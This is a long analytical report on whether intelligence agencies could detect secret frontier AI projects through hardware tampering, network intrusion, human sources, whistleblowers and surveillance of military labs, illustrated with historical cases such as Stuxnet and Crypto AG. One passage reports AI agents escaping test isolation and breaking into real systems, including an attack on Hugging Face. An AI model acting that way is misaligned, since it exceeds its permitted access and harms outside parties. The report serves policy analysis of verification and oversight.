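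| Saved models | The model itself, ready for testing | Later versions, and the owners' intentions |
| Power and cooling controls | Load from hour to hour | Which jobs caused it |

Few of the public accusations involve anything below the second row. NightEagle allegedly took email, and the time-centre operation allegedly began with phones. Email may be a good source, since people write to each other about large projects, but an analyst would be relying on what employees chose to write.

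### Tampering with hardware

An agency can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. NSA staff diverted shipments of servers and routers on their way to targets, installed hidden devices, repacked the boxes and sent them on, according to a June 2010 NSA document published in Glenn Greenwald's *No Place to Hide* (2014). One device began sending signals back some months later. After the disclosure, the network equipment maker Cisco started sending some customers' orders to decoy addresses, which made the intended recipient harder to identify.

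An intelligence agency can go further and own the supplier. Greg Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century* (Washington Post, 2020) draws on internal CIA and German histories to describe the longest-running known example. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. They weakened the machines so that their own codebreakers could read the messages, and sold them to more than 120 countries. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

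The operation lasted nearly half a century, but the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they distrusted the company's apparent Western ties. An overseer who tried something similar with AI hardware would face the same difficulty, because a government with a secret AI programme is the sort of customer that would refuse a foreign supplier.

China already has such suspicions about Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company over what it called back door risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. CTV News reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator cited remarks by American AI experts and proposals by American lawmakers to require location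 tracking, but it didn't identify a back door that anyone had found. A summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

The dispute matters for oversight even if the suspicion is unfounded. Some of the verification methods that Wasil and colleagues list depend on chips that openly report their location or any forbidden use. A country that suspects foreign chips have hidden functions will be harder to persuade that the declared functions are the only ones. If covert tampering were exposed, it could therefore undermine a method that would otherwise have worked with every country's consent.

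A switch to Chinese-made chips would leave American agencies with far fewer ways to get into Chinese data centres through hardware. If Huawei designs a chip and sells it to a Chinese data centre, an American agency has no international shipment to divert and no American designer to approach. It would need somebody inside a Chinese factory, or a way to tamper with the foreign memory or machinery that the factory still buys. The switch will take years, because data centres keep chips for a long time and many of the chips now in China are foreign.

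Supply chains also give China more chances to tamper with equipment in American data centres than the United States has to do the same in China. A study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, covered by Perrigo in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, found that many critical parts of American data centres come mostly or only from China. The study mainly concerned sabotage and delayed deliveries, though, and a transformer made in China does not by itself allow spying.

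One tampered server could reveal useful information about a large training run, because each of the thousands of machines involved holds part of the model and the settings for the job. But a device hidden in the server has to send the data out over the owner's network, where defenders may notice it, and it can't do so if that network has no outside connection.

### Rival companies in the same building

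Many companies don't own the buildings where their servers run. In *colocation*, several tenants rent racks in one data centre and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that this lets an attacker skip most of the hacking. Local contractors routinely swap servers, so a tenant or technician with regular access could plant a device near a rival's rack or replace a component. Flaws in shared software and building systems also sometimes let one tenant see into another's machines.

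Sharing a data centre with a Chinese company is most common in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are expanding alongside American companies. Vacant space is scarce, so tenants take whatever they can find, and landlords rarely tell them who else is on the floor. In January 2025 the American government issued a rule that would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead, along with a 2024 proposal to make cloud providers check their customers' identities.

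Shah and Feldman are warning American companies, and they don't cite a case in which a spy stole a model from a neighbouring rack. By their argument, if a Chinese tenant in Kuala Lumpur can spy on an American one, an American agency working through a tenant or contractor could also watch a Chinese company there. The host country is better placed to spy than either, since its laws may let it compel the operator to disclose data, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out.

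Access to colocation sites, though, would miss the computing that matters most for oversight. Shah and Feldman say these sites account for more than 90% of public data centres but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. The largest clusters fill whole buildings that one company controls, and a defence ministry with a secret project would be unlikely to rent racks in a shared building. A spy in a shared building would be most useful for watching companies that train models abroad, perhaps to get round restrictions on chips at home.

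### Access to some sites is not access to all

An agency like the NSA has to repeat almost every step of an intrusion for each target, so successful intrusions don't show that it can see whatever it wants. The newsletter Risky Business reported QiAnXin's finding that NightEagle set up separate servers for every victim, which prevents one discovery from exposing the rest but multiplies the work. RAND says even the most advanced states only rarely carry out their most demanding kind of operation. Strider counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China, which gives an idea of how many targets there would be in one country.

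The MUSCULAR taps were an exception, because two companies' cables carried the data of hundreds of millions of users. AI training has no obvious equivalent. Each developer runs its jobs inside its own clusters, so a tap on Google's links reveals nothing about Huawei's training.

Agencies also leave some of their access unused. Gellman and Nakashima reported in the Washington Post (*U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show*, 2013) that an NSA programme had planted software on 68,975 machines by 2011. With a staff of 1,870, it was making full use of 8,448 of them, about one in eight. An agency could have access to the right laboratory's computers and still miss the training run because nobody was using that access.

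Covert access can last for years and then end suddenly. According to The Indian Express' *How China-linked hackers targeted NASA, Senate and US critical networks*, American authorities say that hackers working through a Nanjing company targeted NASA, the Senate, the Federal Reserve and others from 2018 until August 2026, when the authorities blocked three of the company's internet domains. Google estimates that another suspected Chinese group goes undetected for more than a year on average, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Most Prevalent’ Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms* (2025). A year of access may be enough for stealing information, but oversight has to continue. An overseer who loses access after a year can't see what happens next, and can't easily tell whether the owner found the intrusion, replaced the servers or moved a secret project elsewhere.

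A defender who finds intruders may also leave them in place and feed them false data. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, did this in the 1980s and described it in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989). He invented files about missile defence, which kept the intruder, who was selling material to the KGB, connected long enough for engineers to trace the call. A laboratory could similarly let a foreign agency read false job records that show only weather forecasting. The agency's best protection is to compare sources that are hard to fake together. For example, job records that show a quiet month are suspect if the cooling towers ran at full load.

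An agency that is caught loses its access and may also be accused of preparing sabotage. China's ministry made that accusation about the alleged spying at the time centre, and a laboratory that finds foreign software in its training cluster might well draw the same conclusion.

### How AI changes the contest

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 had entered the public record for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI for most of the increase. Repairs are slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more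 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a fix.

An intelligence agency gains from the delay, since every unfixed flaw is a possible way in. But it also loses some of its zero-days, because it can't stop AI systems from finding and reporting flaws it has kept secret for years. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the doubling in their number is a poor measure of how much easier spying has become.

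AI agents have also broken into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet during tests.

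These incidents show that agents can get into some companies' systems without a human directing each step. They don't show that agents can remain unnoticed in a well-defended laboratory for a year, which is what an overseer would need. In Anthropic's four cases, the models took no steps to conceal their activity. Publicly reported uses of AI by state-linked hackers have been more modest so far. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes a China-aligned group that used AI to improve an existing attack on a WordPress add-on.

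AI's larger effect may be to save labour. If AI agents could work through the seven in eight machines that the NSA's staff had no time for in 2011, watching each additional site would take less staff time. Defenders can save labour too, and the Chinese security company 360 says it already uses AI agents to connect clues from huge volumes of network traffic. Neither side can count on a long lead from better models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones in hacking skill by about half a year.

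Cryptography is the biggest unknown. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They told the American government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

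If the weaknesses allow someone to read encrypted traffic, taps like MUSCULAR's could become valuable again, and agencies could read traffic they recorded years ago. Old traffic would help reconstruct a project's history but would give no early warning. The opportunity may also be short, because the companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA has urged the most sensitive American networks to adopt these standards immediately, and laboratories in other countries can adopt them too. China also has its own national ciphers, and there is no public information on whether the weaknesses affect them.

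### Security that also shuts out the overseer

As attacks improve, the laboratories are trying to make themselves harder to enter. The usual measure is RAND's scale of five security levels for model weights, each of which should stop a stronger kind of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes a level 5 attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, who work for years with up to $1 billion.

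In a May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 or approaching level 3. This was an informal judgement, and some laboratories have probably improved since. Even so, *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access in April 2026. A determined state agency could presumably have done at least as well.

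The draft standard aims to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Almost every measure in it would also stop an outside observer:

- An *air gap*, meaning physical separation from all outside networks, would cut off ordinary intrusion. Spies have crossed air gaps before, most famously with the Stuxnet software in Iran, but with far more effort.
- Links between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one wouldn't expose the traffic.
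- Shielded rooms and racks would contain the radio emissions that can reveal what a computer is doing.
- Inspections of components, and chips that resist tampering, would make altered hardware harder to use.
- The weights would sit in an inner enclave with a physical limit on how much data can leave.

The limit on outgoing data is the only measure that hinders theft more than observation. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy out, while a page of job records would take a few thousandths of a second. A laboratory that concentrated on protecting its weights could therefore stop a thief and remain fairly open to an observer. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider it reasonable for a company to protect its weights at level 4 and its research ideas only at level 2. With the air gap in place, however,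 even the page of job records has no route out.

An overseer can't solve this by hoping that laboratories stay insecure, because the flaw that lets one agency read the logs may let another agency, or a criminal, steal the model. An agency that keeps a flaw secret to watch a Chinese laboratory may also leave American laboratories exposed if they run the same software.

The better American laboratories become at keeping out Chinese spies, the less China can learn about whether they are respecting an agreement, since it can't send inspectors into them. The American government can, so it loses little from the added security. The United States would have the same trouble in China if laboratories there adopted the same protections, and the draft is public for anyone to use. Government laboratories for secret work probably have many of these protections already.

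Level 5 would be expensive and slow, and it may be years before any company reaches it. Until then, network intrusion is likely to reveal a fair amount about some laboratories, and the least about the best-protected ones. People remain harder to isolate than machines. Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated recruiting and exploiting people as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. A researcher who has seen a large training run start can tell someone outside about it, despite any limit on outgoing data.

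## Spies, insiders and whistleblowers

People who work on an AI project usually know what it is for. Job records might show that 10,000 chips ran for five months, but a team member can say whether the model was meant to translate documents or plan cyberattacks. They can also say what the managers want to build next and which experiments failed. A failed training run can use as much electricity as a successful one, so an agency that only watched the building could mistake a struggling project for a dangerous one.

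A person can also reveal a project that nobody was looking for, as defectors did with much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A satellite analyst or a hacker has to suspect a particular place or network first, but a worker who decides to talk already knows where the project is.

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human sources more valuable. As AI makes technical collection cheaper, more governments will have good satellite pictures and intercepts, so any advantage will depend more on what only people can tell them. Mulligan's examples include leaders' intentions, files on air-gapped systems and the existence of an "off-switch" that an AI's builders would hide from it in case it escaped control.

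Governments could also use AI to hide real communications among fake ones. If a government generated ten fake phone calls for every important real one, an eavesdropper could record them all without knowing which were real, but a human agent might know that a particular call took place. If AI weakens encryption, spies can still use methods that involve no electronics, such as a *dead drop*, where one person leaves something in an agreed place for another to collect.

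The argument from cheap technical collection is stronger for competition between governments than for oversight. One well-placed agent may give a government an advantage, but oversight has to cover every laboratory. Mulligan writes about what intelligence officers ought to do and makes few claims about current operations, so the article isn't evidence that agencies have sources inside AI laboratories.

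### From first contact to a trusted source

A CIA case officer spots a possible source, assesses them, builds a relationship, recruits them and handles them as an agent. The agency doesn't publish how long this takes, but criminal cases give some idea. The Boston Globe's *Chinese spy agency rising to challenge the CIA* (2023) describes Ji Chaoqun, whom Chinese officers recruited shortly before he left to study engineering in the United States in 2013. He joined the US Army Reserves, hoping to get a security clearance and eventually a job at the CIA, the FBI or NASA. By his arrest in 2018 he had supplied the names of at least nine possible recruits, but he apparently hadn't got a job at any of the three.

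An intelligence officer can get information sooner by recruiting someone who already has access, and some of the early recruiting can happen online. Outlook India's *The Spies In Your LinkedIn Inbox?* describes fake consulting firms, allegedly linked to Chinese intelligence, that offered American officials well-paid research jobs. The first reports could use public material, and requests for inside information came later. An AI engineer approached this way could probably answer several such requests before questioning who the client was.

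Intelligence officers traditionally recruit sources through money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego. Mulligan adds that many people in AI have mixed feelings about their work. Some care more about the danger from AI itself than about helping America beat China, and an officer would need a different pitch for them. Officers also have to recognise useful information. Mulligan doubts that most would notice a passing mention of extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips, and recommends basic AI training for all case officers.

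Many of the most valuable agents began as *walk-ins*, people who offered their services unasked, but most walk-ins are deranged, lying for money or sent by the other side. AI makes the lying easier, because someone with a plausible job title can give a language model the names and work of colleagues and have it produce a steady supply of believable invented secrets and matching documents.

Lie detection is unlikely to show reliably which volunteers are genuine. Mulligan cites an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even with 98% accuracy, if 1,000 people volunteered and 20 were genuine, the system would pass about 20 genuine sources and about 20 of the other 980, so about half of those it passed would be false. A better test is to ask the source for something that other evidence can confirm, such as the week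 when a new building will begin operating.

Officers then have to stay in contact without getting the source killed. According to the Boston Globe, Chinese intelligence officers asked contractors for an AI system that would instantly compile dossiers on people in Beijing's embassy district from cameras, number plates and phone data. American officials say Chinese intelligence now has it. Such a system can also search old recordings, so a meeting that nobody noticed at the time could expose an agent months later.

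Even so, software can't pick out the one paper cup that contains a memory card from the thousands dropped in a city each day. But it can check every cup dropped by a known intelligence officer, so Mulligan expects the CIA to need more officers with no visible link to the government. Dead drops are also slow. In one scenario that Mulligan quotes, the agent comes a week after the officer. If the reply took as long, getting an answer to a single question would take at least two weeks, which is fast enough to follow a training run of several months but too slow to help in an emergency.

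### How many people know enough

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives estimates of the number of people relevant to frontier AI research that range from thousands to tens of millions. The low estimate covers the technical staff of the leading companies, while the high one includes every software engineer and everyone at AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable.

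That figure covers the whole world, and any one secret project might employ only hundreds of those people. Data-centre technicians, electricians and guards would add to the pool, but they mostly know where the machines are and how hard the machines are running, rather than what the model is for.

Intelligence agencies can list researchers fairly easily, because many have put their names on papers, spoken at conferences or posted their employment history online. But the host country's security service can make the same list and watch everyone on it. Companies are becoming more careful too, and some, including OpenAI, are hiring from US intelligence (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). If a foreign intelligence officer approaches the wrong researcher, they may report it and put the whole team on guard. A researcher who does leak may also be easy to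 identify, because in a team of 50, only two or three people may have known the leaked detail.

The odds that somebody talks depend heavily on the size of the group. Nobody knows what share of AI workers would talk in a given year, so the table uses two invented rates to show the effect. It assumes that each person decides independently.

| People who know about the project | Chance of at least one source in a year, if 1 person in 1,000 talks | The same, if 1 in 10,000 talks |
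|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.5% |

AI could move a project down this table. Scher expects that by the time any international agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. Mulligan accepts that intelligence from human sources is worth less overall when fewer people have access. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but an overseer can't monitor the systems in a laboratory it hasn't found. People would still have to install the chips and repair the cooling systems for some time, so builders and technicians may remain available as sources after most researchers have gone.

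### The collapse of the CIA's network in China

An intelligence agency that has sources one year may lose them the next. In 2010 the CIA was learning more about the Chinese government than it had in a long time, thanks to sources deep in the Beijing bureaucracy. By the end of that year it was receiving fewer reports, and in early 2011 senior officers realised that the sources were disappearing. According to The Irish Times' *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*, China killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of them by the end of 2012, including one it shot in a government courtyard in front of his colleagues. Former officials quoted in Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) put the number of executions at around 30, including people close to the sources.

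Investigators argued bitterly about the cause. Some suspected a traitor, while others blamed carelessness, because officers often took the same routes to the same meeting points, and some met sources in a restaurant where Chinese intelligence had planted microphones and employed the waiters.

Foreign Policy's sources thought a flawed communications system best explained the speed and accuracy of the arrests. The CIA gave new sources a temporary online system, because any of them might turn out to be working for China. It was supposed to be separate from the main system for trusted sources, but a technical error connected the two. When the FBI and the NSA tested the temporary system, they found that a skilled intruder could get from one to the other. The CIA had brought the system from the Middle East, where governments watched the internet less closely than China did.

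*Statement on the fatal flaws* (2022), by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, supports the view that the CIA's online methods were weak. Citizen Lab began with one website that the CIA had used to communicate with an informant in Iran. Using public records, it identified a network of 885 such sites disguised as pages about news, sport or the weather. It concluded that a motivated amateur who knew of one site could probably have mapped the network while it was still running.

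The suspected traitor was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage* announced his 19-year sentence for conspiring to pass defence information to China. But NBC Miami's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to 19 Years for Conspiring With Chinese Spies* notes that prosecutors never charged him with passing any. Prosecutors said he knew the names of sources in China, while former officials cited by Foreign Policy said he wouldn't have known the identities of the sources who were lost. The official task force concluded that the losses had a combination of causes.

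An overseer with agents in several laboratories could lose them all through a breach of a shared communications system or a single traitor at headquarters. The overseer might not notice for months, because a source who stops reporting may be in prison, may be lying low, or may have nothing to report because little is happening at the laboratory.

### Recruiting again, in public

After the losses, CIA officers in China went back to meeting sources in person, which takes longer and has its own risks. The agency has also begun to advertise for informants. Geo News' *CIA publishes recruitment video seeking informants from China* describes a two-minute film with Chinese subtitles about how to contact the agency safely. Another video, from February 2026, shows a fictional Chinese officer who contacts the CIA because he is disgusted with corruption in the army. *CIA pitches Chinese military officers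 on helping the US in new video* (Cohen, 2026) reports that, according to an official, the campaign has produced new sources inside China.

CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers* quotes an official as saying, "If the videos didn't work, we wouldn't be releasing more videos," but the CIA declined to give figures. The quote is weak evidence that the videos work, because the agency gains from the claim whether or not it is true. The claim encourages other volunteers and may make Chinese commanders suspicious of their own staff. China's foreign ministry promised "all necessary measures" against foreign spying.

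The CIA knows that it needs targets outside the military, since few AI researchers are army officers. In a speech in September 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that much of the relevant information is now in the private sector (MeriTalk, *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*). The CIA is also taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years. Beijing reacted angrily to comments by Ellis that month implying that American agencies were spying on it (CNA, *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks*, 2026).

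The shift towards companies had begun by 2023, when the Boston Globe reported that the CIA had doubled its spending on China since Biden took office and was putting far more effort into gathering information about Chinese companies that develop AI. Some policymakers said privately at the time that China's companies and military kept surprising them.

### Alice Huang and Nvidia

American intelligence had more success following Alice Huang, a top executive at Singapore-based Megaspeed. The company buys Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rents the computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Between June 2024 and February 2026, its sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology.

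According to Swan, Haberman and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, American officials concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset who passed information to Beijing. Their surveillance also revealed a close relationship between her and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the world's leading AI chip company. Satellite images and chip sales figures would not have revealed that relationship.

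Officials briefed President Trump about a year before the story became public, and he chose not to act on the information. Nobody gave Jensen Huang the warning that Americans sometimes receive when a foreign intelligence service is targeting them. Swan and colleagues couldn't establish whether officials stayed silent to protect the surveillance, which a warning might have exposed. Leaders can also have political reasons for not using intelligence. Companies that have been affiliated with Alice Huang kept buying Nvidia chips in 2026.

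Nvidia says the meetings between the two were ordinary contact with a customer, and that customers like Megaspeed receive no sensitive trade secrets and nothing relevant to national security. It also says it has investigated and debunked the claim that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "groundless smears and slanders". Alice Huang didn't respond to requests for comment.

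CIA director John Ratcliffe first spoke publicly about the case on 5 December 2026. *CIA chief broadly confirms Alice Huang's ties to Chinese intelligence*, by Barnes and Haberman, reports that he described an effort by several agencies to track her, but answered in general terms when asked about her work with China's Ministry of State Security. In November, Outlook India had reported that American officials stressed that investigators had not concluded she acted as a spy, and that Singapore had never investigated her for espionage. The public evidence that she had contact with Chinese intelligence is therefore stronger than the evidence that she knowingly worked for it.

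The surveillance also doesn't seem to have established what happened to the chips. One of the most useful clues came from an ordinary visit in late 2024, when a Commerce Department official found Nvidia equipment still in boxes at Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. This suggested that somebody was shipping the equipment in or out rather than installing it.

### The Chinese ministry's search for chips

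The case may belong to a wider effort. Buckley and Barnes, in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, report that the Ministry of State Security has run a secret campaign for at least two years to obtain advanced chips. Foreign officials, speaking anonymously, said that the minister, Chen Yixin, created a working team that reports directly to him, helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips, and collects intelligence about the chip industry and its supply chains. China has rejected the spying claims in the Alice Huang case as "pure fabrication", but Chen has written publicly about the need to overcome foreign "blockades" on technology.

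Alex Joske, a consultant who studies Chinese security agencies, told Buckley and Barnes that the ministry is comfortable using businesses as cover and using sources who don't know whom they are working for. Such sources can reveal little under questioning, which makes the network harder to uncover.

The campaign makes it harder for an overseer to count China's chips, but it also creates people worth recruiting. Customs records can suggest that smuggled chips reached China, but a driver, broker or warehouse manager might know the delivery address. They also have less reason than a researcher to be loyal to a laboratory, and the authorities probably watch them less closely.

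### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can come forward without an intelligence officer having to find them. Scher ranks them first among eight ways to deal with covert projects under an international agreement, ahead of both kinds of intelligence gathering on the list. The ranking is informal and reflects both effectiveness and drawbacks such as lost privacy.

Scher proposes secure and anonymous channels for reports, with rewards modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The programme gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that the government collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents costs nearly $4 billion to build. If the penalty equalled that cost, the reward would be roughly $400 million to $1.2 billion, enough to tempt even a well-paid researcher. But the overseer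 would have to collect the penalty first. It might be able to collect from a company with assets abroad, but is unlikely to collect from a defence ministry, so rewards for exposing military projects would need other funding.

Money also doesn't protect a family from arrest, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their relatives. World leaders could add some protection by declaring that secret AI research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. If there is no agreement, or the host government ignores it, that government will regard an engineer who reports a military laboratory to foreigners as a spy.

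A recruited agent can stay in place for years and answer new questions, but has to keep communicating secretly. Such communications may have exposed many of the CIA's sources in China. A whistleblower may need to make contact only once, and after escaping abroad can speak freely, but only about the project as it was when they left. Large rewards for whistleblowers would attract the same kind of fabricators that trouble the CIA, and a government could send false whistleblowers to waste inspectors' time.

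A ban on frontier AI research would change who could report secret work. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Some people who carried on might develop doubts once their work was a crime. But a secret project would probably choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers than an ordinary company of the same size.

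## Secret military laboratories and the record of hidden weapons programmes

A military laboratory can combine nearly all the defences that hinder intelligence agencies. An air gap protects its computers, security officers vet the staff, and guards keep strangers away. The site may be underground and have its own power plant. The defence ministry can hide the laboratory's budget in a larger one and give the neighbours a cover story.

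The operators of a large AI cluster can easily adopt several of these defences. Training needs little outside contact, because staff can bring in the data on disks and carry out the finished weights the same way. Guards cost almost nothing compared with a cluster worth billions of dollars. Vetting is also inexpensive, although it shrinks an already small pool of researchers. A cover story is easier to find than for most weapons, since a ministry can say that its supercomputer forecasts the weather or simulates aircraft, and the machine may do such work some of the time.

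An AI cluster is much harder to put underground than a weapons plant. Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, according to the White House's *U.S. Background Briefing on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). At 300 watts per centrifuge, which is probably an overestimate, the machines would draw only 0.9 megawatts. That would power about 900 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100,000 would need more than a hundred times as much power, all of which would have to be removed from the mountain as heat.

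A private power plant hides the electricity bill but adds to the heat. A generator that is 40% efficient gives off 150 megawatts of heat for every 100 megawatts of electricity it supplies. That electricity also ends up as heat, so the site would have to get rid of 250 megawatts. Diesel generators with that output would need about 600,000 litres of fuel a day, or 20 large tanker lorries. A gas pipeline or a nuclear reactor would avoid the lorries, but somebody would have to build it. However well the ministry guards the site, it also has to get its chips from one of a few makers.

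A military laboratory can therefore hide what its machines are doing much more easily than it can hide that it has a lot of them. A ministry might prefer to put the project in an ordinary-looking civilian data centre, which would be hard to pick out among the many others. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified 856 organisations with a stake in China's AI data centres. An intelligence agency would struggle to work out which of them also served the military.

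### How Stuxnet crossed an air gap

The best-known intrusion across an air gap is Stuxnet, the software that the United States and Israel used against Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in the late 2000s. It interfered with the controllers that ran the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that the attackers bypassed the plant's own defences by infecting the portable computers and USB sticks of contractors, who carried these devices past the guards and connected them to the equipment as part of their normal work.

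At least one person may have played a more deliberate part. DutchNews' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) summarises an investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant, which named Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in the region. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) reports that Dutch intelligence recruited him in 2005 and that he installed equipment containing the software at Natanz in 2007. De Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that an Iranian engineer was thought to have done it. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) warns that the whole history of the operation rests on opaque and selectively available sources, so the details may change again.

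If the Dutch account is right, about two years passed between recruiting the engineer and getting the software into the plant. The attackers also needed to know the plant extremely well. Langner concludes that they must have tested the software on a working copy of part of it, with real uranium gas. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell researcher, argues in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that intelligence was the operation's main expense. Much of the necessary knowledge was in engineers' heads and not on any computer, so people on the ground had to collect it.

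An agency that only wanted to read files wouldn't need the replica, because it wouldn't have to break anything. Its task would also be easier because an AI cluster runs on more standard equipment than a uranium plant. But it would still need someone with a reason to touch the right machines.

The attackers also had some luck. Somebody uploaded a copy of the first version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but nobody recognised it for about six years. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that a few more failures could seem normal. But the attackers apparently lost their original means of access. A later version could copy itself from one computer to another. Langner takes this as a sign that the attackers either could no longer reach authorised staff directly or now wanted to attack equipment that other contractors had installed. This version spread to roughly 100,000 computers around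 the world, and a Belarusian security company found it in 2010.

Outsiders still disagree about how well the operation worked. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and considered Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the nuclear programme back by two years, while Slayton estimates less than three months. International inspectors visited Natanz regularly throughout, but this didn't settle the question. Judgements about a laboratory that inspectors never visit are likely to be even less precise.

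Oversight also needs a continuing connection to the target, which sabotage can do without. Once Stuxnet was on the controllers, it needed no further instructions, and according to Langner the attackers couldn't have called it off. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the connection to the attackers' servers, so they could no longer see what was happening or change anything. The copies already inside could carry on, but software meant to report on the plant would have become useless.

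Computers infected with Stuxnet sent their addresses and basic settings to the attackers' servers. Langner thinks this may have revealed the contractors' other clients and perhaps even nuclear sites that the attackers didn't know about. However, a report can't leave an air-gapped site until somebody carries it to a computer with an outside connection. If a contractor came every three months, an overseer would get four reports a year, and most of a training run could be over before the first arrived. The laboratory could stop even these reports by lending contractors computers that never leave the building, a precaution that secret laboratories have had sixteen years to learn from Natanz.

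### What agencies knew about earlier secret programmes

Stuxnet attacked a plant that was already publicly known, so earlier hidden weapons programmes are a better guide to whether agencies would find a secret laboratory.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. The following year it set up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian drug and vaccine institutes that secretly worked on weapons. Western agencies had suspicions, particularly after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a vaccine plant looks much like an anthrax plant from above. The scale of the programme became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

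The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If the average was 30,000, they had worked about 480,000 person-years before a senior insider revealed the programme's size. That makes a leak rate of one in 1,000 or even one in 10,000 people a year look optimistic for a closed military programme. However, few Soviet scientists could travel, and most of the staff probably knew little about the whole programme. Other sources may also have talked without becoming publicly known.

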